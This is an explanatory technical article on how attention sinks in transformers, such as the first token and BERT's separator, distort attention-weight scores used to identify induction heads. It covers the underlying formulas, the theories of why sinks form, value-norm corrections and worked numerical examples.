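# Attention sinks as a confound in scoring attention heads: induction, copying and entropy measures

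## How attention heads are scored, and what an attention sink is

Attention heads are the components of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another. The transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one. Every layer has several heads, and each head adds information from some positions to the vectors at others. Large models have thousands of heads, so researchers sort them with numerical scores to learn what they do. Many of these scores come from attention weights, which are the shares of a head's attention that go to each position.

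Many heads put most of their attention weight on the first token of the text, a full stop or a line break, but take almost no information from it. Researchers call such positions attention sinks. A head that attends to a sink most of the time can score low on a task it performs well, and two heads with the same score can behave quite differently.

### What one head computes

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) writes this arithmetic separately for each head. At every position $i$, the head multiplies the running vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices to produce a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query at one position and the key at another determine how well the two positions match. The value vector is what the head reads from a position if it attends there.

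The match between query $i$ and key $j$ is their dot product, usually divided by the square root of the key's dimension $d$. A function called softmax turns the matches into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

The sum runs only up to $i$ because models that predict the next token let each position look backwards and at itself, never ahead. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights and multiplies the total by an output matrix $W_O$:

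$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Queries and keys determine which positions a head attends to, and the OV map, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes from the vectors at those positions. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. A position can therefore have an attention weight of 0.9 and contribute almost nothing if the OV map sends its vector close to zero.

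Softmax also makes each query's weights positive and sum to exactly 1. Adding the same number to all of a query's matches leaves the weights unchanged, so uniformly poor matches produce the same weights as good ones if the differences between them are the same. A head with no relevant position to attend to must therefore still put its weight somewhere. If it spreads the weight evenly, it writes a blend of everything that came before, but if it puts the weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero, it writes almost nothing. The second behaviour is called a no-op, after the processor instruction that does nothing.

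### Induction heads and the scores that pick them out

The best-known kind of head is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a text and "Ada" has just appeared again, an induction head attends to "Lovelace" and raises its probability as the next token. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the position after it. The vector at "Lovelace" therefore contains information about "Ada", which the query from the second "Ada" matches.

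Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by two properties it shows on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The first is prefix matching, in which the head attends to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated. The second is copying, in which the head's output raises the attended token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes that token's probability. They used random tokens to make repetition the only cue, because in ordinary prose a head could attend to a likely next word without having matched any earlier sequence.

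The induction score measures prefix matching alone. Take $N$ random tokens and repeat them once, so that the second copy occupies positions $N+1$ to $2N$. The token at position $i$ in the second copy first occurred at $i-N$, and the token after that occurrence stands at $i-N+1$. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the score as the average weight on that position:

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

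A perfect score is 1. Studies run the test differently. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* uses 1,000 common tokens repeated once, whereas Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times and averaged over ten such sequences. They also put a start-of-sequence token in front, and explain in a footnote that some heads which match prefixes on real text would otherwise get "anomalously low scores". The start token therefore changes the scores of some heads even though it has no bearing on the repetition. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) averages over 1,000 random sequences and divides by the total attention mass. This division does not correct for sinks if the total covers all positions, because a query's weights, including any on a sink, already sum to 1.

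The induction score uses only the attention weights, so some researchers add a second measure. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) pairs it with logit attribution, which passes the head's output through the model's final layer and measures how much that output favours the correct token.

A copying score measures how much a head raises the probability of the token it attends to. Some versions use only the OV map, and others use the head's output on a sample text. Attention entropy, $H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$, measures how widely query $i$ spreads its attention. It is zero when all the weight is on one position and $\log n$ when the weight is spread equally over $n$ positions.

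### Attention sinks

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named the attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, identifies a sink's essential property as the mismatch between the large share of attention a token receives and the little it contributes. High attention alone therefore does not make a token a sink. A query's sink mass, written $s$, is the total weight it gives to sink positions, and a head's sink mass is the average of $s$ over queries.

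*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the first token's running vector is far longer than those of other tokens from an early layer onwards, while its value vectors are much shorter than average. Its keys are also short, but they still score highest against the other tokens' queries because they point in nearly the same direction.

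Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a strong sink can serve as a no-op only if its value is small. Suppose a query gives the sink a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, the head's output has length at most $\delta$, and no value is longer than $V_{\max}$, with values measured after the output matrix. Then

$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}} \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

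If a head puts 90 per cent of its attention weight on the sink and outputs exactly zero, the sink's value vector can be at most about a ninth as long as the longest value vector in the sequence, because the other tokens have too little weight to cancel a longer one. But a sink does not always have a short value vector. In image models, Fesser and colleagues also found sinks that have ordinary value vectors and pass the same content to many positions.

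Sinks form most often at the first position, whatever token is there. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) attributes this to the fact that tokens cannot attend to later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention there applies the same linear transformation for every prompt, and the model can learn weights that push any token in that position towards the extreme values typical of a sink. Many models put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token first, but a sink does not need one. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trained language models of about 120 million parameters with and without a fixed BOS token. A model trained without one formed sinks on the first token in 65 per cent of its heads. When BOS always came first in training, the figure was 91 per cent, but it fell to 0.05 per cent when they removed the token at test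 time. Removing it also raised the model's prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so scoring the heads of such a model on text without BOS means scoring a model that no longer works.

Full stops, newlines and other delimiter tokens can also become sinks. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, their vectors are unusually large after the normalisation step in the early layers. As a result, in several heads they attend mostly to themselves and end up nearly as isolated from context as a first token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that from the third layer of Llama 2 7B onwards, attention concentrates on the starting token and one other. Most match scores between ordinary tokens in that model are negative, while scores with the two sink tokens are slightly positive, which is enough after exponentiation to give the sinks most of the weight.

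The sink's location can also move. In the open model Mistral 7B, *House of Cards* (2024) found the extreme values on the first full stop when the text had no BOS token. Placing BOS at the start moved these values from the full stop to BOS, while inserting it after the full stop left both tokens with extreme values. In BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, the separator token plays a similar role.

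To measure sinks across a whole model, most researchers follow Gu and colleagues. For each head they average the weight that all $T$ queries give to the first token, and then count the share of heads whose average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\text{Sink}_1^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\!\left( \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i1}^{(l,h)} > \epsilon \right)$$

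Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads in each layer, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The usual threshold is 0.3, and *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) still uses this metric. By this metric, 99 per cent of the heads in Llama 3 8B have a sink on natural text and 91 per cent have one on random tokens, which the induction test uses. In OpenAI's older GPT-2 XL, 77 per cent have a sink on natural text and 70 per cent on random tokens. The sink vanishes from Llama 3 8B when the input is one token repeated, because every position then has the same vector. The induction score uses a different input, a repeated sequence of random tokens.

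The share of heads counted as sink heads depends heavily on the threshold, and Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. Barbero and colleagues set it at 0.8 and found sinks in 46 per cent of the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model that scored 99 per cent at 0.3. The prompts differed, but much of the gap probably comes from heads whose average weight on the first token lies between the two thresholds. Such heads divide their attention between the sink and other tokens, or switch from one to the other, and a single count of "sink heads" doesn't show how many of them there are.

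### Why sinks form

If a head must sometimes do nothing, but softmax doesn't let it attend to nothing, a sink seems like the obvious solution. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of this intuition for a simple task. Each sequence starts with BOS, one random later position holds a trigger token, and every token except BOS carries random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, excluding BOS, and at every other position it must output zero. The paper shows that a model with a single softmax attention layer can bring its worst error close to zero only if, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, it puts almost all its weight on BOS at every non-trigger position.

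The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the head gives appreciable weight to an ordinary token at some non-trigger position. The output there must be zero, and Ran-Milo reduces the problem to short sequences to bound each token's contribution separately, so the contributions cannot cancel. The OV map must then send that token's vector, and those of a range of similar tokens, to nearly zero. But at the trigger position, the same OV map has to pass the content of those tokens into the average. Two tokens with different content would therefore give almost the same output where the task requires different ones. The head can attend to BOS without this contradiction because BOS carries no content that is needed later.

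The result is weaker for models with several layers, where it shows only that at least one layer must have a sink at some non-trigger position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads each, Ran-Milo found a head that put almost no weight on BOS while others formed clear sinks. Replacing softmax with ReLU attention, whose weights can all be zero, removes the need for a sink, and models trained that way solved the task without sinks. The theorem covers one synthetic task and requires an output of exactly zero in the limit, which is a demanding condition for a head in a real model. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, also object to the proof's assumption that any pair of tokens which can occur together somewhere in a sequence can also occur at positions 2 and 3. They reach a more general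 result without it. Under mild conditions, which they checked in trained language models, a head outputs zero on some share of tokens if and only if it has a sink.

Barbero and colleagues explain attention sinks by their effect on the whole model. Each attention layer mixes the vectors of different tokens, and after many layers the vectors become too similar to distinguish the tokens. They derive a bound on how strongly a change in one token can affect another at the end of the network. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each path between the two tokens through the layers, then sums these products over all paths. Weight that goes to a sink leaves less for other tokens, which makes the products smaller and slows the mixing. The account predicts more sinks in larger models and in models with longer contexts.

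There is good evidence that training on longer contexts produces more sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained models on the same number of tokens with different context lengths and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens and many at longer lengths, with similar final losses. The evidence that larger models have more sinks is less clear. The share of heads above the 0.8 threshold rises from 46 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B to 73 per cent in the 70B version and 78 per cent in the 405B version, but Gu and colleagues compared five model families and saw a clear increase with size in only one. Their lower threshold may partly explain the difference, since a share already at 99 per cent can barely rise. In a third experiment, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Google's Gemma 7B and found that the change spread much further through the model when BOS was removed. This result is harder to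 interpret because removing BOS can break a model in other ways, as the jump in loss in their own small models shows.

A head could limit mixing equally well by having each token attend to itself, and Súkeník and colleagues find that this diagonal pattern is common in trained models. Limiting mixing therefore doesn't explain why attention goes to a sink instead. They calculate that a sink needs smaller weights in the query and key matrices over a wide range of conditions, so training that penalises large weights would favour it. They also confirm the premise that more even attention makes the tokens more alike, in most heads of the models they measured.

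The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Ran-Milo explains what a sink does for one head, while Barbero and colleagues explain what many resting heads do for a deep network. Both rely on the same example, a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that acts when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS. That head's value vector is longest at the apostrophe and shortest at BOS.

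Newer designs address the constraint directly, for instance with a learned gate that can shut off a head's output after softmax. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) describes strong reductions in first-token attention from such gates, though the mechanism remains unclear. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a more than ninefold reduction in a 15-billion-parameter model, but finds no conclusive effect in its own small models, whose gates had not learned to close. BERT, GPT-2 and the Llama models have no such gate.

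### The problem in one formula

Take a single query with sink mass $s$ and a target token that is not itself a sink, such as the token after the earlier occurrence in the induction test. Let $p$ be the target's share of the weight that remains once the sinks have taken theirs. The weight on the target is then

$$a_{\text{target}} = (1 - s) \times p$$

The same holds for a score averaged over many queries, provided $p$ is the total weight on targets divided by the total non-sink weight. Averaging each query's share instead gives a slightly different number if the head puts more weight on the sink for some kinds of query than for others. An attention-based score gives only the product of $1-s$, which reflects how often, or how fully, the head is active, and $p$, which describes where it attends when active.

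Suppose two heads both have an induction score of 0.3. The first gives 70 per cent of its attention weight to the first token and the rest to the correct target. The second has no sink and spreads 70 per cent of its weight over unrelated tokens. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the first head's output is almost entirely the target's value vector, scaled by 0.3, while the second head's output mixes the target's value vector with those of the unrelated tokens.

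Sink mass also varies between training runs of the same design, so one fixed correction per design won't work. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, training runs of the same plain softmax model from different random starting points ended with sink masses from 0.089 to 0.455. Heads at those two extremes would differ in score by a factor of about 1.7 even if they divided their non-sink attention identically.

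## BERT's separator token: large attention weights, small contributions

Researchers first documented the problem in detail in BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT learns by predicting masked words from the context on both sides and by judging whether one passage follows another. Every input begins with a start token, CLS, and each passage ends with a separator token, SEP. Most of the studies below use BERT-base, which has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

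### Half the attention on one token

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT-base on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens and measured how much attention each type of token received. In layers 6 to 10, SEP received more than half of the attention. If attention were spread evenly, a token that occurs twice in 128 would receive about 1.6 per cent. Heads in the early layers often attended mostly to CLS instead, and heads in the last layers often attended mostly to full stops and commas, possibly because these tokens are nearly always available. Every input contains CLS and SEP, training never masks them, and full stops and commas are the most common tokens after "the".

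Clark and colleagues doubted that SEP attracts attention because it holds a summary of its passage for other heads to use. Building such a summary would require SEP to attend broadly to the words in the passage, but more than 90 per cent of its attention goes to the two SEP tokens.

Clark and colleagues proposed instead that heads attend to SEP when their own function does not apply. For example, the tenth head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs. Direct objects attend most to their verbs in 86.8 per cent of cases, while a rule that always picks the word two places back is right in 40 per cent. In this head, words that are not nouns mostly attend to SEP. They speculated that this attention is a no-op.

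They also calculated how strongly BERT's prediction loss $L$ responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to SEP becomes high, the response to the weights on SEP is very small. A no-op would produce this result. If $f(x_j)$ is the vector that the head would write if it gave position $j$ all its weight, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} \cdot f(x_j)$$

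and a short $f(x_j)$ makes the product small. But the product is also small if $f(x_j)$ is long and points in a direction that hardly affects the loss. The calculation also varies one weight while holding the others fixed, which softmax does not allow. A head that takes weight away from SEP has to give it to another token, whose vector may be long. The gradients are therefore consistent with a no-op, but they do not measure how much a head reads from SEP.

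This problem mostly did not affect the labels that Clark and colleagues gave to individual heads. They took the most-attended word as each head's prediction, excluding SEP and CLS, and they note that including those tokens would have changed the accuracy of most heads very little. A head that attends to the correct verb usually gives it more weight than it gives SEP, so the prediction stays the same. By contrast, any weight on a sink lowers an average of weights, such as the induction score.

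### Measuring what each token adds

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured what heads read from SEP directly. Their method starts from the head's output written as a sum with one term per token. BERT adds a constant vector $b_V$ when it computes each value vector, so the sum becomes

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = W_O(W_V x + b_V)$$

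The function $f$ is the OV map plus a constant. Because attention weights are positive, the length, or norm, of each token's term is $a_{ij}\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$. Kobayashi and colleagues measure the token's contribution by this length and call the method norm-based analysis. Measuring contribution by the weight alone amounts to assuming that $f(x_j)$ has the same length for every token.

Suppose a head gives SEP a weight of 0.8 and a verb a weight of 0.2, and that $f(x)$ has length 0.5 for SEP and 5 for the verb. Their contributions then have lengths 0.4 and 1.0, so the verb receives only 20 per cent of the attention weight but accounts for 71 per cent of the summed lengths.

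Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much the length of $f(x)$ varies in BERT-base, using 992 Wikipedia sequences released by Clark and colleagues, with an average of 122 tokens each. In a typical head, the standard deviation of the length was 22 per cent of the mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. Most of this variation comes from $f$, which stretches some directions more than others. The lengths of the input vectors vary less, with a standard deviation of 12 per cent of the mean, because BERT normalises the vectors at the end of each layer.

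By weight, SEP, CLS, full stops and commas again stood out, as they had for Clark and colleagues. By length, their contributions were generally small. Kobayashi and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the weight on a token and the length of its $f(x)$, where −1 would mean that larger weights always go with shorter vectors:

| Attended token | Rank correlation between weight and length of $f(x)$ |
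|---|---|
| SEP | −0.69 |
| CLS | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

An appendix to the paper describes the second quantity as the weighted length averaged over queries. But the main text is probably right, because the number of data points in the table matches one per query.

Within one head and one text, a given SEP token has the same $f(x)$ for every query, so the vector is as short when the head is active as when it performs a no-op. The correlation for SEP must therefore come from differences between heads, between texts and between the two SEP tokens, not from a head shortening the vector whenever it performs a no-op. The paper's heat maps clearly show that the heads that give SEP the most weight tend to be those in which its vector is shortest.

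Common words also contribute less to BERT's attention output than rare words do, even though they receive about as much attention weight. The length of $f(x)$ rises with a word's rarity (rank correlation 0.75), while the attention weight is almost unrelated to rarity (0.06).

### How this changed the reading of heads

When a head attends mostly to SEP, its weight map shows one bright column and little else. The lengths of the weighted vectors support Clark and colleagues' interpretation of this attention as a no-op, and they imply that the faint remainder of the map may supply most of the head's output. Reading the weights as a measure of importance can therefore overstate the separator's role.

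Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, reached a similar conclusion using a different correction. Value vectors in BERT-base have 64 dimensions, so when a text has more than 64 tokens, some patterns of weights make the weighted value vectors sum to zero. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) introduced effective attention, which subtracts this part of the weights. Sun and Marasović fine-tuned BERT on five language tasks and used a classifier to sort the attention maps by shape. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows logically from another, the correction reduced the share of maps with only vertical stripes, which are typical of attention to delimiters, from 27.9 to 11.5 per cent. It raised the share with blocks, where words attend within their own sentence, from 4.5 to 32.6 per cent. On a sentiment task, both shares changed by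 only a few percentage points.

Effective attention would be an awkward basis for a head score because its weights can be negative or greater than 1, and Kobayashi and colleagues show that it is identical to ordinary attention on short texts. The two methods also disagree about CLS. Its contribution is small when measured by vector length, but hardly changes under effective attention. This may be because the models differ. Sun and Marasović associate CLS with training for a specific task, and their models had this training while the model of Kobayashi and colleagues did not.

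Changing the model gives better evidence that heads use delimiters to do nothing. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, investigated why BERT contains a few extreme internal values, which make it hard to store the model's numbers at lower precision. In the last layers, more than 97 per cent of these values occurred at SEP, full stops and commas. A head linked to the extreme values sometimes put nearly all its attention weight on delimiters with small value vectors, so it changed almost nothing. At other times it gave some of its weight to other tokens and updated only certain positions.

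Bondarenko and colleagues attribute the extreme values to softmax never producing a weight of exactly zero. To reduce its output further, a head needs ever larger differences between its match scores, so training keeps increasing the internal values that produce them. When they trained BERT with a clipped softmax, which can give exact zeros, to test this, the largest internal value fell from 735 to 20. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly from 4.49 to 4.41. With a tenth as much clipping, the largest value was still 688.

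A token with a small contribution can still be necessary to the model. *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking* (2019) examined a BERT model that ranks passages by how well they answer a query. CLS and SEP received the most attention, and deleting them from the input lowered ranking quality by 15 per cent. The paper attributes the drop to BERT relying on these tokens to tell the query from the passage. But deleting a token changes the input to every layer, so the experiment does not show what information any one head takes from that token.

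### A test with known answers

When weights and lengths disagree, there is no independent reference in BERT for deciding which is right. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore compared the two on translation, where people had already marked which German word corresponds to which English one. They trained German-to-English models and, for each English word, picked the German word with the largest weight or the largest weighted length. They did this both at the step where the model receives the English word as input and at the step where it predicts that word. The alignment error rate measures how far the resulting pairs differ from the human ones. The table gives the error rates, in per cent, for the best layer, averaged over five training runs.

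| Model and step | By weight | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 4 heads per layer, word as input | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| 4 heads per layer, word as output | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| 8 heads per layer, word as input | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| 8 heads per layer, word as output | 49.3 | 43.4 |

Lengths did better in all four comparisons. With an error rate of 25.0 per cent, they also did better than one standard alignment program (28.4 per cent) but worse than another (21.0 per cent). The gains are less certain when the English word is the input than when it is the output, because the weight-based results varied more between training runs. Their standard deviations with the English word as input were 3.7 points with four heads per layer and 8.9 with eight, compared with 1.7 and 1.2 with it as output.

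The gain came mainly from another sink, the token that marks the end of the German sentence, which often received a large weight but had a short vector. Kobayashi and colleagues kept this token among the candidates and treated choosing it as finding no match, whereas earlier studies had probably removed it. Some of the advantage of using lengths may therefore come from avoiding this one token, which could also be done by excluding it.

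The layer with the largest average contribution was not always the one that aligned words best. With four heads per layer, it had the lowest error, 25.0 per cent, when the English word was the input. When the English word was the output, the layer chosen in the same way had an error of 83.0 per cent. A layer's contribution may therefore be large but have little to do with the task being scored.

### What lengths leave out

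Measuring contributions by vector length ignores direction. If a head attends to two tokens whose vectors have equal length and opposite directions, each counts as half of the total, although they cancel and the head's output is zero. The SEP result is fairly safe from this problem, because a sum of vectors cannot be longer than the sum of their lengths. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which studies diffusion language models that, like BERT, use context in both directions, uses this inequality to explain why attending to short vectors has almost no effect. A long contribution is harder to interpret, since other tokens may cancel it. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) therefore replaces length with the distance between a token's vector and the total output, but *Contribution Weights* (2026) argues that distance cannot distinguish vectors that reinforce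 the output from those that oppose it.

The analysis also takes the head out of its surroundings. BERT adds the output of the attention heads to the vector already at that position, a step called the residual connection, and then normalises the sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the method to both steps. Normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Once that standard deviation is known, the rest of the calculation can be done term by term, so the result still splits exactly into one vector per token plus a constant. They then compared the part that comes from other positions with the part that comes from the position itself:

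$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{part from other positions} \rVert}{\lVert \text{part from other positions} \rVert + \lVert \text{part from position } i \rVert}$$

In BERT-base, the estimated share of the result that comes from other positions is 97 per cent using attention weights alone and 85 per cent using the lengths from the 2020 method. It falls to 22 per cent when the residual connection is included, and to 19 per cent when normalisation is included as well. Including the residual connection therefore changes the estimate far more than switching from weights to lengths. SEP's contribution remains small, because the residual connection does not affect how tokens compare within a head. But even a head with large contributions may change the running vector only slightly. The 19 per cent figure does not apply directly to most current models, because they normalise before the attention layer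 instead of after it.

### From BERT to left-to-right models

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* linked BERT's separator to the first-token sink of models such as Llama, and later measurements support the comparison. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) examined five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*. In each model, the first token's value vector was typically 5 to 30 per cent as long as an ordinary token's in the same head.

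Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, tested whether models need this short vector by setting it to zero. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, zeroing it only in heads that gave the first token more than 75 per cent of their attention left the average score on nine benchmarks at 70.4. Zeroing it in every head lowered the average to 64.1 and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 75.4 to 50.3. Fu and colleagues call the loss negligible, which is fair for the larger Qwen3-14B, where the average fell by one point, but not for the 8B model. Heads with very strong sinks seem to get nothing useful from the first token, but some heads that give it less weight evidently get something, so it would be a mistake to treat the first token as empty in every head.

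Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, found that attention in BERT concentrates on CLS in the early layers and on SEP later, whereas in Llama, Mistral and Gemma it concentrates mainly on the first token throughout. A score for BERT that excludes only one of the two tokens would therefore correct some layers and miss others. Excluding the first token is not always enough in left-to-right models either, since the same study found several weaker sinks in Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that when BOS was moved from the start of the text to position 8, the sink in Llama and Mistral models moved with it.

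BERT's separator token (SEP) and the first token of a left-to-right model both take in little from the rest of the text. The first token can attend only to itself, whereas SEP could attend to every word but mostly does not. Evidence from newer models also goes against the idea that sinks hold a summary of the text. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* examined three such models and found that a classifier given the vectors at the most-attended positions could not identify a text's topic better than chance.

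A short vector can still have an effect if nearly every position receives it. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that handle several kinds of media, describes the sink's value as a shared bias in the outputs of all tokens. Turning each head's output towards that value improved performance. Value-weighted attention gives such a bias a low score, which is correct for a single query but can understate the bias's effect on the whole model.

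Some newer models have a sink that contributes exactly nothing, because it has no value vector. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, for example, adds a learned number to the denominator of softmax, which absorbs attention. Ordinary sinks can remain after this change. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that when the Chinese company MiniMax tried the same method, the learned sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token still received a substantial share in others.

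## Induction heads that rest on the first token

An induction head has something to copy only when the current token has appeared before. Otherwise, it must put its attention weight somewhere else. Researchers used causal scrubbing to study a small language model with two attention layers of eight heads each. This method tests an explanation of a model by replacing the parts that the explanation treats as unimportant with values from other texts. Two heads in the second layer, 1.5 and 1.6 (counting layers and heads from zero), looked like induction heads. They often attend to the first token if the current token is new to the text, and otherwise to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. In "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", where the model splits the surname into three tokens, head 1.6 attends from the last "urs" to an earlier "ley".

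The model relies on these two heads. Replacing their outputs with their outputs on other texts raised the prediction loss from 0.160 to 0.213 on tokens chosen because repetition helps to predict what comes next. But an induction score for such heads depends both on how well they find matches and on how strongly they attend to the first token.

### How the first token lowers the score

Suppose an induction head has reached a repeated token. Its query has a match score of 8 with the target, 7 with the first token and 0 with each of 100 other tokens. Softmax gives the target a weight of

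$$a_{\text{target}} = \frac{e^8}{e^8 + e^7 + 100} = \frac{2981}{2981 + 1097 + 100} \approx 0.71$$

The first token gets 0.26, and the other 100 tokens share the remaining 0.02. If the current token has not appeared before, no position scores 8, and the first token's weight rises to about 0.92. The first token's match score is 7 in both cases. This score acts as a threshold, so the head attends mostly to the first token unless another position scores higher.

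If the first token's match score rises from 7 to 9, the target's weight falls from 0.71 to 0.27, although the head finds the target as well as before. The target still scores 8 and still receives 97 per cent of the weight outside the first token. The ratio of the first token's weight to the target's weight is $e$ raised to the difference between their match scores, so each point added to the first token's score multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output keeps its direction and shrinks to 37 per cent of its former length.

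A strong sink can also reverse the order of two heads, so that head X, which rests heavily on the first token but matches well, scores below head Y, which rests there very little and matches poorly.

| | Head X | Head Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sink mass | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Target's share of the remaining weight | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Induction score | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Weight on other ordinary tokens | 0.04 | 0.57 |

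Head Y scores higher, but it gives more weight to unrelated tokens than to the target. Any cutoff between 0.36 and 0.38 would keep Y and discard X. Removing the first position and rescaling the weights would give X a score of 0.90 and Y 0.40.

Rankings matter because researchers often keep only the highest-scoring heads. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) selects heads this way and measures what they contribute to speech recognition by blocking their attention to the speech. Softmax redistributes the blocked weight over the rest of the context. In a head like X, most of that weight would probably go to the first token, almost switching the head off. A head like Y would instead write more of the unrelated tokens' content. The same intervention could therefore do different kinds of damage to heads with nearly equal scores.

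The error is small for the highest-scoring heads. Neither factor in $(1-s) \times p$ can exceed 1, so a head that scores 0.9 has a sink mass of at most 0.1. A score of 0.3 or 0.4 is much harder to interpret.

### Which queries the score includes

The first token has the largest effect when the average includes queries that have nothing to match. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* excludes those queries. Its test places BOS before 50 random tokens, repeats the 50 tokens once, and averages over the 49 queries in the second copy that have a target in the first. If the average covered all 101 positions and counted queries without a target as zero, a perfect head would score only 0.49, and the score of the head in the first example would fall from 0.71 to about 0.35.

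The difference between the two kinds of query is large in trained models. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), which tested GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, reports that induction heads look like pure sinks on generic text, with their attention on BOS. When a random sequence is repeated once, their attention stays on BOS throughout the first copy, but 0.84 to 0.93 of it moves to the induction target in the second. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes something similar in models that learn from examples to add one to the result of every sum. Many of the heads involved attend to BOS, mostly at positions that don't affect the task.

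Heads that give the target at least 84 per cent of their attention on matched queries can give BOS at most 16 per cent, so correcting for BOS would change their scores little. But studies usually identify induction heads by their high scores, so they can miss heads with a strong sink. The number of missed heads can't be worked out from the figures for the best induction heads.

### Random tokens or ordinary text

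The type of text affects how often and how strongly a head's attention moves away from the first token. In a repeated random sequence, the match with the first copy grows as the second copy proceeds, so by the tenth token of the second copy, the last ten tokens all match. In other tests, only one token matches. For example, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses 10,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Each sequence begins with a start token and contains a token A once in each half, with a token B after the first A. All the other tokens are random.

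This difference matters for heads that respond more strongly to longer matches, as many do. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured this in Mistral 7B on 100 stretches of 2,048 tokens, with sinks excluded. A token that follows a two-token match receives more than twice as much attention as one that follows a single-token match, and a token that follows a three-token match receives still more. In some heads, a second matching token raises attention about tenfold. The two-layer model studied with causal scrubbing behaves similarly. An explanation that let its induction heads use the last three tokens recovered 76 per cent of their effect on the loss, compared with 62 per cent for a simpler explanation.

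A head can therefore shift its attention away from the first token in one test but keep it there in another. In the earlier example, if a one-token match scores 6 instead of 8, the target's attention weight is 0.25, and most of the remaining weight is on the first token.

Hoogland and colleagues describe their score as measuring attention from the second A to the first A. An induction head attends to the B that follows the first A, so a perfect one would score zero. The description is probably a slip, because they report that the score rises in the model's two induction heads just as the model becomes better at using context.

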